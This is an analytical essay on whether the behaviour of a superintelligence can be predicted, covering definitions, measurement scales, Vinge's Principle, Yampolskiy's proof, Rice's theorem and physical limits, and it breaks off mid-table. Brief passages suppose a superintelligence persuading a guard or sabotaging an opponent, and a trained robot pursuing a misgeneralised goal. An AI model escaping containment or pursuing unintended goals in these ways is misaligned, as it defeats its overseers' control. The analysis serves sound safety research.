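# What can be said about the behaviour of an intelligence far beyond human ability

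## What "far smarter than people" could mean, and what counts as a prediction

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field that matters to people. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and computer scientists argue about how one would behave because the answer bears on whether people could build it safely. Their arguments often contain a tension. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, call a future with such agents difficult to predict or even to conceive. They also report the argument that superintelligence could pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Anyone who accepts both statements has to hold that some kinds of prediction are possible even if others are not.

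Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings that writers have given to the word "singularity". One, which Sandberg credits to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is a prediction horizon, meaning that once superhuman intelligence emerges, nobody can foresee the future from present knowledge and experience. The scope of that claim depends on how far the system exceeds human ability and on what one is trying to predict.

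### Definitions and forms

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the paper's most quoted passage, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

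The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name and form. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) defines it as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. His 2014 book of the same title loosens this to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so a system could qualify even if people still beat it at a few things.

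Some room for exceptions is necessary anyway, because people already perform as well as possible in some domains. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore grades performance domain by domain in *Superintelligent*. A machine can be subhuman, about as good as people, weakly superhuman (better than all humans most of the time), strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman or at least optimal across all cognitive domains. At tic-tac-toe, for example, it could only play perfectly, so a careful child would draw with it.

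Bostrom's book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the example of a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour of first thinking about the problem. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A large team of Einsteins would be an example. Quality superintelligence is harder to define. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes it as a mind at least as fast as ours and qualitatively much more intelligent, and the usual illustration is the difference between humans and other animals. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post, Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", because each is good at different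 tasks, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others.

### Whether "a thousand times smarter" has a meaning

Writers often express the gap between human and superhuman intelligence as a multiple. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set their minimum at a general intelligence "2-3 orders of magnitude greater than the human level", or a hundred to a thousand times. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) takes issue with a futurologist who told CNBC that AI could be billions of times smarter than humans.

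Multiples such as "twice as much" only make sense on a scale with a true zero. Length has one, so two metres is twice one metre. Temperature in Celsius has a unit but an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

IQ fails this test badly. An IQ score is a rank within a reference population, scaled so that the average is 100 and each standard deviation is worth 15 points. The highest rank among eight billion living people corresponds to an IQ of about 195. A score of 10,000 would lie 660 standard deviations above the average, and no population exists in which anyone could hold that rank, so the number measures nothing. The tests also transfer poorly to machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests without having the broad abilities that may accompany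 such a score in people.

Elo ratings, which measure playing strength in chess and other games, do somewhat better, because the difference between two ratings gives the expected score of a game. But adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave every forecast unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and "twice the Elo" is meaningless. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* also points out that if one player beats another every time, the results cannot show whether the winner is twice as good or a million times as good.

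Three quantities do allow ratios: speed, the number of copies, and the length of task that a system can complete.

For speed, *Superintelligence 5* gives the figure from Bostrom's book, that computer components run ten million times faster than neurons. (Bostrom had put the advantage of an artificial neuron at a million in 2009.) Such a ratio between parts does not carry over to finished work. If a fraction *p* of a process runs *s* times faster and the rest runs no faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

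1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at nine-tenths, the whole becomes at most ten times faster, even when *s* is ten million. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck can hold back a self-improving machine. Measured speeds today are far below the hardware ratio. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI agents work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete successfully.

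An AI model can run as many copies at once, which no human expert can do. To evaluate one model, METR launches about 1,000 separate runs of it, which in theory could all finish within about a day. How much the copies achieve depends on whether the work can be divided among them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact, which a person running at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, while ten people searching together would do it only a bit sooner. Research may also be hard to divide. Thorstad cites a count of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, which fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He attributes the fall to good ideas becoming harder to find, a difficulty that artificial researchers would face too.

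The third quantity is METR's time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's probability of success against human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The scale has a true zero, so two hours is twice one hour. METR doesn't treat work that can be trivially split up as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A model with ten times the horizon of another can finish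 longer jobs of the kind that METR tests, but that doesn't make it ten times as intelligent.

A more basic objection than the one about units is that "general intelligence" is too unclear a concept to be multiplied. Thorstad reports that several philosophers doubt the concept is cogent. He has some sympathy with them, but he grants the concept for the sake of argument and criticises the assumed growth rates instead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do make the objection. They imagine someone listing every type of cognitive task, giving each a weight and adding up a system's results. Model X might return a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible Model Y with other weights would return a very different score. They regard intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they think the possible goals and environments are too many and too varied to measure on one scale.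 On that view, nobody can plot an intelligence explosion, because intelligence is not a single quantity.

The objection is sound against claims that a system is some number of times smarter than people, but it does much less damage to Bostrom's definition, which needs no common scale. If one system beats another at every task on a list, it ranks higher under any positive weighting of the tasks. The weights matter only when each system wins at some tasks, and a system that wins at virtually all of them leaves little to dispute. "Far smarter than people" can therefore mean a wide lead in almost every field, without specifying how many times smarter the system is.

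Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system will come about. As long as machines differ from us in architecture, they expect people to keep some advantages, and they think a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities is more likely than superiority almost everywhere. Their argument is a reason to expect gaps in a system's abilities, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many or how large. Even a few gaps would matter to a forecaster, because a plan that is brilliant in most respects could still fail at a step a person would find easy.

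### Where systems stood in late 2026

Today's systems fit the mixed description. Machines have long beaten every human at arithmetic and chess, and general-purpose models now do many programming tasks faster than professionals. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use (operating a computer by looking at the screen). METR also finds that agents do substantially worse when judges assess their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. These gaps may have narrowed since, given the rate of improvement.

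Tests hard enough to measure AI models are running out in the areas where models are strongest. To place a model, METR needs some tasks that it can do and others that it cannot. For this reason METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, then solved some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 hours to 66, and quoted METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. By mid-August it had added no newer model.

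When the best systems score at or near the top of a test, researchers know less about how far apart those systems are than they did when the systems were weaker. Such scores don't show that ability has reached a limit or that it has become unlimited.

### Agents, goals and expected utility

Most arguments about superintelligent behaviour concern agents, which are systems that take in information about their surroundings and choose actions that affect them. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal.

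The standard mathematical model is the expected-utility maximiser, an agent that scores outcomes and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*, it computes

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P is the probability of the outcome given the action and U is its score, or utility.

Suppose an agent's final goal is to get medicine to a village. Arrival today scores 10, arrival tomorrow scores 7, and no arrival scores 0. The mountain road gets the medicine there today with probability 0.8, but there is a 0.2 probability that a rockfall has blocked the road and the medicine never arrives. The expected utility of the mountain road is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The valley road is certain to work but takes until tomorrow, so its expected utility is 7. The agent therefore takes the mountain road.

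Now suppose the agent has a radio. A call would reveal whether the road is open, but the delay would take half a point off every outcome. With probability 0.8 the road is open and the agent scores 9.5; otherwise it takes the valley road and scores 6.5. The expected utility is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 6.5 = 8.9, so the agent calls first. The call has no value in itself, but knowing whether the road is open has become an instrumental goal, and it would be one whatever the cargo was. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals of this sort.

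The scores have no natural zero, and multiplying them all by ten and adding a hundred would not change the agent's choices. The model is also an idealisation. People routinely depart from it, and a highly capable machine need not contain anything like a table of utilities.

### Four kinds of prediction

An observer who knows about the medicine and the two roads but not about the radio might try to predict any of four things.

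| What the observer predicts | In the example | What the observer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Exact actions | The agent will take the mountain road | The agent's goal, its options and its information |
| Final results | The medicine will reach the village | The agent's goal, and that it is capable enough |
| What the system cannot do | The medicine will not travel faster than light | A law of physics or a mathematical proof |
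| General tendencies | The agent will find out about the road, whatever its cargo | The agent's situation, and that it has some goal |

When the agent calls, hears of a rockfall and turns into the valley, the prediction of its exact actions fails, but the forecast of the result still comes true. Vinge's Principle is the claim that you cannot predict exactly what an agent smarter than you will do, because if you could, you could do as well yourself. It does not rule out the other three kinds of prediction. The observer can also infer that, because the mountain road was available, whatever the agent does instead must have an expected utility of at least 8 by the agent's own estimate.

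*Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives a numerical example in which a forecaster can predict the range of a quantity but not its exact value. The example starts with *x* = 0.5 and replaces *x* by *x*² − 1.9 at each step. An error of one ten-billionth in the starting value makes any forecast of *x* useless after about 44 steps. Yet *x* always stays between −2 and 2, and a forecaster can predict this from a crude measurement.

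Claims about what a system cannot do are the most secure, but they hold only for the situation that the law or proof describes. If tic-tac-toe consists only of marks on a grid, no intelligence can force a win against a player who makes no mistakes. In a real game, as Yudkowsky notes, a superintelligence might sabotage its opponent, so a person could rely on a valid proof and still lose.

A structural claim predicts a general tendency from an agent's situation, without knowledge of its particular goals or plans. It is more informative than a physical limit, which only rules out what the system could never do, because it describes what the system is likely to do. But it assumes that the system has goals, which the definition of superintelligence does not require. A system could outperform people in nearly every field by answering questions, without steering towards any outcome of its own, and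 a structural claim about agents with goals would not apply to it.

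## The argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

The best-known claim that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence comes from *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge expected technology to produce minds greater than human within thirty years, and thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had perhaps felt the problem first. Vinge reported that they could once set their fantasies millions of years in the future, but now felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they could not know.

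Vinge had met this problem in his own fiction. After a story called "Bookworm, Run!" he never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first human being with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent a rejection that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The article *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia, opens with Vinge's account of the letter. Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on AI.

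A novelist can get round part of the difficulty by spending a week on a reply that a character gives in a second, or by having a detective name the murderer the author has already chosen. These methods work for a character who thinks faster than the author but not for one who thinks better, because no author can write a genuine proof or invention that is beyond their own ability.

Vinge drew a similar distinction. His "weak superhumanity" is what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence, and he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than extra speed. He found it hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he thought the best guesses about the future would have to start from it, and he made some. He expected strongly superhuman minds to consist of many competent components, to communicate at rates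 far beyond speech, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also thought some notions of ethics would still apply to them. These are guesses about general tendencies. The wall stopped him from writing the story, which would have required him to work out the particular choices of particular characters.

### Vinge's Principle, step by step

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the novelist's problem to every domain too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

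1. Suppose you could name Deep Blue's move in every position, before your own clock ran out.
2. Every move open to Deep Blue in a position is also open to you.
3. You could therefore always play the move you expected from Deep Blue.
4. Your games would then go as Deep Blue's games go, so you would play at least as well as it does.
5. But Deep Blue is the better player, so there are positions in which you cannot name its move in time.

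The reasoning is valid, but it shows only that you will fail to predict Deep Blue's move in some positions, not how many. When an opponent captures Deep Blue's queen and Deep Blue can capture back, a beginner can usually name the reply. Someone who predicts nine moves out of ten correctly need not be a strong player. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all forty moves of a game correctly is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, and one bad move can lose a game.

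The forecast also has to arrive in time. A reader commenting on the Arbital article suggests that a person could find Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pen and paper. But Deep Blue examined billions of positions, and a person who checked one every second without sleeping would need more than thirty years for each billion. The reader wonders whether this makes Deep Blue more intelligent than people or only faster. Either way, the calculation by hand would take too long to predict a move before it was played.

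Arbital's wording also excludes help from a machine. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could find its move by running the copy on the same position. That works for a chess computer, but it doesn't help with an AI that nobody has yet dared to run, because running a copy means running the system.

Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is elsewhere, because both sides have the same moves, so a player who can predict a move can also make it. But a person can predict that a crane will lift a ten-tonne beam at noon without being able to lift the beam. Similarly, a machine might act through ten thousand copies of itself, and an observer could foresee every message the copies sent without being able to send them all. Such a forecast involves no contradiction, so the argument gives no reason to think it is impossible.

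### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the same reasoning as an impossibility proof. He claims that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

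How much the proof shows depends on how many of the system's decisions a person is assumed to predict. If the assumption is that the person predicts all of them, the proof shows that nobody can do that. Someone might still predict nearly all of them, because the conclusion would hold even for a system that surprised people once in a million decisions. If the assumption is that the person predicts only one decision, the proof fails, because a person can get one decision right, or a thousand, without being as smart as the system.

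Being able to predict a decision doesn't imply being able to make it, as already seen in chess, because the forecast may come too late or the forecaster may lack the means to act. The step from making the same decisions to being equally smart is even weaker. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence so that it answers every question in French. Anyone who knows this about the design can predict the language of the next answer, and a French speaker could answer in the same language without being able to work out the content. Yampolskiy could reply that knowing the design isn't enough to predict what the answers will be. That is true, but it supports only the narrow reading of his proof, that a forecaster will fail to predict some decisions.

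Yampolskiy's commentary is more moderate than the paper's title. He writes that the result does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance, but limits how well such prediction can work, especially with superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. He concludes that AI can never be completely safe, but people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

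Yampolskiy also proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between what an observer believes before and after an event. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that it grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. For individual chess moves, the rule can't hold without limit. An observer who gives each of twenty legal moves a probability of 5% receives log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of surprise from any of them, whether the player is a master or a far more advanced machine. This is because the observer can list the possible moves, which may be impossible outside a game.

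### Options that the observer has not thought of

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot say precisely what it can and can't do there. The observer who did not know about the medicine agent's radio was in this position. A novice playing a strong chess program is in the same position, but only on the board, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

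An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than its observer. Yudkowsky notes that a machine might search a part of the strategy space that people find hard to handle, and so surprise them while being less competent overall. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. A surprising move by itself is therefore poor evidence of superior intelligence.

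Strong cognitive uncontainability arises when the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from the eleventh century a way to cool a house. Running cold river water over the surfaces would make sense to them, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, because they wouldn't know that a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates or that pressure changes its boiling point. They could look at the correct plan and not recognise that it would work, though they would know it did as soon as the machine was switched on and they felt the cold air.

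According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, uncontainability is most likely in "rich" domains, where more computing power keeps producing improvements on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because players can explore it completely. Nor is a problem with one excellent solution that nobody can reach by degrees, such as guessing a long random password, where every wrong guess looks equally bad and a cleverer guesser has no advantage. Arbital's main example of a rich domain is human psychology. Strong uncontainability is also most likely in rich domains, because they are more likely to contain rules that people have not discovered.

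The argument applies less in domains that people understand well. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's examples of a poorly understood domain and a well understood one. Human psychology is complicated, and researchers have often found its weaknesses surprising, so a superintelligence would probably find more. In chemistry, people have observed the rules with great precision and know where they come from, so even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. A forecaster therefore has much less basis for saying that a superintelligence could never persuade a guard than for saying that it could never make gold this way.

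### Surer of the result than of the moves

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure of the result, as the observer was unsure of the medicine's route but fairly sure it would arrive. Arbital illustrates the idea with a thought experiment.

Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down a probability for every legal move. Another machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both machines, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

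You would also react differently to a surprise. If RandomBlue plays a move to which you gave a 1% chance, you assume it drew a blunder at random, and your hopes rise. If Deep Blue plays the same move, your hopes fall, because Deep Blue, like the medicine agent, passes over a good option only for one that it rates at least as highly. You already thought the move you expected was good, so the one it played is probably better than you realised.

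A forecast of a game's result can be more informative than forecasts of the moves, even though the moves decide the result. On the website for their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* with "In some respects, but not in every respect." They explain that the rules of chess determine what follows from any sequence of moves, but no mind can work through all the possible games. A stronger player knows more truths about those games than you do, and you know that those truths count against you even though you don't know what they are. For example, they could predict that the chess program Stockfish 17 would beat them, even though they could not predict its moves.

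Deep Blue's programmers relied on the same kind of knowledge. To build a superhuman player, they had to give up the ability to foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched through possible continuations and what it was searching for. This justified their belief that it would play to win. Anyone who designs an agent smarter than themselves has to approve the design on similar grounds, without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

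Yudkowsky and Soares extend the lesson to AI systems acting in the world. They argue that the smarter these systems are, the harder it is to predict what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will achieve whatever goal they were pursuing. This prediction doesn't identify the goal. We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers wrote it in. Predicting that Stockfish will win also depends on its opponent being weaker. When two copies of Stockfish play each other, we can't predict which will win from its superiority to people, and the same problem would arise for a superintelligence with a rival of similar ability.

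In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that knowing an agent's goals would come close to solving the problem of prediction, but ask how anyone would know them. If a goal is only a summary of what the agent tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them, then inferring the behaviour from the goal is circular. If the agent picks up the goal in training, the training may not reveal what that goal is. The essay gives the example of a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Released into the world with a supply of red paint, it starts painting the ground, because it had learned to prefer red floors.

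Arbital suggests that when an agent's past actions have all led to one kind of result, an observer may infer that the result is the agent's goal and expect more of the same. The labyrinth case also shows a limit of this method, because "find the square" and "stand on red" fit the robot's past actions equally well. The two goals lead to different actions only when the robot gains a new option, and a system that becomes far more capable gains many new options at once.

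Structural claims would avoid the problem, since they don't depend on the particular goal. Arbital gives the example of an abandoned alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could infer that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

### Rice's theorem and the single program

The limits described so far come from comparing the forecaster with the agent. Yampolskiy also cites limits from the theory of computation, especially a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, such as working as a calculator, rather than how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

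No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it works as a calculator. This follows from the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect test for calculators existed, and you wanted to know whether a program P ever stops. You could write a program Q that first runs P and, if P stops, works as a calculator from then on. If P runs forever, Q never adds any numbers, so Q is a calculator only if P stops. Testing Q would therefore tell you whether P stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

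People nevertheless make reliable calculators, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Rice's theorem implies that every testing method fails on some program, but not that there is a program on which every method fails. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* with *n* greater than 2, and stops when it finds them. For centuries nobody could have said whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it would run forever. Mathematicians settled the question for this particular program without a general method.

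The theorem also applies as much to a program of a few lines as to a superintelligence, so it can't support the idea that systems become less predictable as they become smarter.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still distinguish an AI from a calculator, because a highly intelligent system could plausibly simulate any program. Its builders would therefore have to show that its harmful behaviour doesn't depend on one of the undecidable cases. That is reasonable to ask of anyone who claims certainty. But being able to run any program doesn't make everything about a system depend on which program it runs. A laptop can run almost any program, and its owner still knows that it will switch off when the battery is empty.

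They also make their own argument that no simple procedure could predict with certainty the behaviour of a single highly intelligent agent. Deliberating, they suggest, means weighing reasons, and no agent can know for certain how its deliberation will turn out before going through it. If such a procedure existed, the agent could run it on itself and know the outcome before deliberating. They support the premise about self-prediction with intuition and don't claim to prove it. They also concede that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic prediction. For example, one of them can be fairly sure, without deliberating, of not having ice cream for dinner.

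They also use the good regulator theorem to cast doubt on probabilistic prediction. In their statement of the theorem, anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They infer that a controller for an advanced AI would have to be about as complex as the AI, and therefore just as hard to predict. This inference seems too strong, because how detailed a model has to be depends on what it is meant to control or predict. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature of a room without modelling the movement of the air.

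Work on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by fixed rules, supports the same point. Stephen Wolfram argued that some of these processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their later states is to run every step. Yampolskiy quotes a finding by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld that such processes can still be predictable at a coarser level of description. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small details.

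### The exchange of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity from thirteen people, including himself, and Vinge replied to each. Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could ever match people, but most of this group's criticism concerned his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Bostrom thought that the word "singularity" combined three claims. Verticality is the claim that technical progress will become extremely fast, Superintelligence that superhuman minds will exist, and Unpredictability that people today cannot know what will follow. The first two could be true even if Unpredictability were false. Bostrom regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so tended to create "a mental block". A year earlier, in the mailing-list post *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997)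 had argued that if the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it exists only relative to an observer and would not occur for anyone who found a meaningful prediction to make.

His main objection was practical. Anyone convinced that nothing can be known about the later world would have no reason to try to bring about a good outcome, since they could not anticipate the effect of anything they did. People might really be that helpless, so the objection doesn't prove that such knowledge is possible. But it does show that someone who claims total ignorance cannot consistently give advice, and this applies to warnings of catastrophe as much as to promises of abundance. It also applies to Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people were free to set the initial conditions and could make things happen in less harmful ways, which assumes that they can foresee something about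 the results.

Bostrom went on to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, a forecaster could use economic reasoning to predict parts of their behaviour. And since people would create the superintelligence, a forecaster could start from the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into a state that contained as much as possible of what they valued. He admitted that knowing those values might not be enough to work out what that state would look like. Each forecast rests on an assumption that could fail, for instance that the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. But people can examine and debate these assumptions, which would be impossible if nothing could be known about a superintelligence.

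The physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" means, since few predictions are certain. To predict something, he argued, is only to give different possible futures unequal probabilities. Nobody could be sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Nielsen therefore found it "ridiculous" to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. They could at least exclude some possibilities, for example by appealing to physics. He was less sure that anyone could say much about such a world's social, political and economic institutions, which are hard enough to forecast without AI.

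In the mailing-list discussion, *Re: The Singularity* objected that this kind of reply missed Vinge's worry. People in 1798 failed to predict 1898, it noted, but Vinge feared being unable to imagine the possibilities at all, which is worse than being wrong about which one would come true. This is cognitive uncontainability under another name, and it makes Nielsen's standard harder to meet, since nobody can assign a probability to a future they have not thought of. Forecasters can partly get round this by asking a question such as "Will the system still be running in a year?", which divides all possible futures into two groups, including those that nobody has imagined. They can then give the two groups unequal probabilities, though with less confidence than if they knew the ways of reaching each.

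Hanson doubted that each level of intelligence is incomprehensible to the levels below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. Vinge held that superhuman minds would make the future impossible to predict. Hanson thought they would make it uncertain, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers who used the word "unknowable" to shut down discussion.

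In his replies, Vinge softened his position and restated it as two claims, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a vast amount of processing beneath it. He also liked to speculate about such minds, and thought that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly enough.

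In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". He found it hard to object to the milder wording and questioned the speed of the change instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to envision. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted an argument for that. He didn't get one he considered adequate. His reply to Vinge's next message, included in the selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), begins "O.K. Uncle" and complains that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

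The complaint has some merit. "Less understandable" doesn't specify how much less, and a forecaster can accept it and keep forecasting. Vinge still kept the word "singularity". Another contributor had proposed "horizon", but Vinge thought it suggested the kind of change human minds had always adapted to, and he expected a difference closer to that between a chimpanzee and a person.

Vinge made a more definite concession to Nielsen, agreeing that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach after the singularity. He had once suggested that any goal would then be attainable if a human could state it and objectively measure success, but Nielsen had listed things that appear to be physically or mathematically impossible for any machine.

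## Limits that physics, computation and chaos place on any mind

Nielsen won that concession from Vinge by excluding whatever a law of nature or a mathematical proof makes impossible, a method that requires no knowledge of how a superhuman mind works. These limits apply to both a pocket calculator and a superintelligence, whatever their purposes. Nielsen used the method again in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), where he wrote that superintelligent systems won't be able to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or violate the laws of physics. He added that they probably won't be able to solve the halting problem or find quick solutions to a class of notoriously hard search problems.

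In 1998 Nielsen had used the method against what he called the Defeatist Hypothesis, the idea that new technologies will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so there is no point in forecasting. He replied that even if the first half is true, people poorly understand what the laws allow. They can improve that understanding, and sometimes they find new limits in old theories.

### Limits hidden in known physics

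Special relativity implies, as Nielsen notes, that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send a message into the past. Nobody has seen either happen, so faster-than-light communication is very probably impossible for any mind.

The speed of light limits how a large mind could work. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth. A processor running at three billion cycles a second completes 200 million cycles in that time. A mind spread over the planet would therefore have to let its parts act without waiting to hear from each other, whatever its goals. Light is still much faster than the signals in a human brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a head, while light travels 450 kilometres in the same time.

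Nielsen's best example of a limit that people found late is the no-cloning theorem. He dates it to 1982, when two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies unknown quantum states. The proof uses only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a combination of the two, and what a machine does to 0 and to 1 determines what it does to any combination. A machine that turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11 must therefore turn the equal combination 0 + 1 into 00 + 11. But two copies of that combination would be (0 + 1)(0 + 1), which is 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, so the machine fails to copy it.

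The idea behind the no-cloning theorem is somewhat older than Nielsen's date. In the late 1960s Stephen Wiesner designed quantum banknotes that nobody could forge. Aaronson, in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, describes them as one of the most direct uses imaginable for the theorem, which implies that no intelligence could copy one. The theorem doesn't stop an AI from copying itself, because an ordinary program consists of known 0s and 1s.

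### How far brains and chips are from the limits

Two limits concern the cost and speed of computing. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat,

E = *kT* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure takes a memory cell that could have held either 0 or 1 and resets it to a single value, and the lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

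Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run, because it limits how often a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another. In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If the computer could use all of its mass as energy, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. It would also be at around a billion degrees, so it is unlikely to be built.

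The table compares these limits with a human brain and with Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI work released in 2022. The brain's figures are rough and assume 20 watts of power and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, each carrying about one signal a second. The chip's figures assume 700 watts and 16-bit arithmetic.

| | Brain | H100 chip | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
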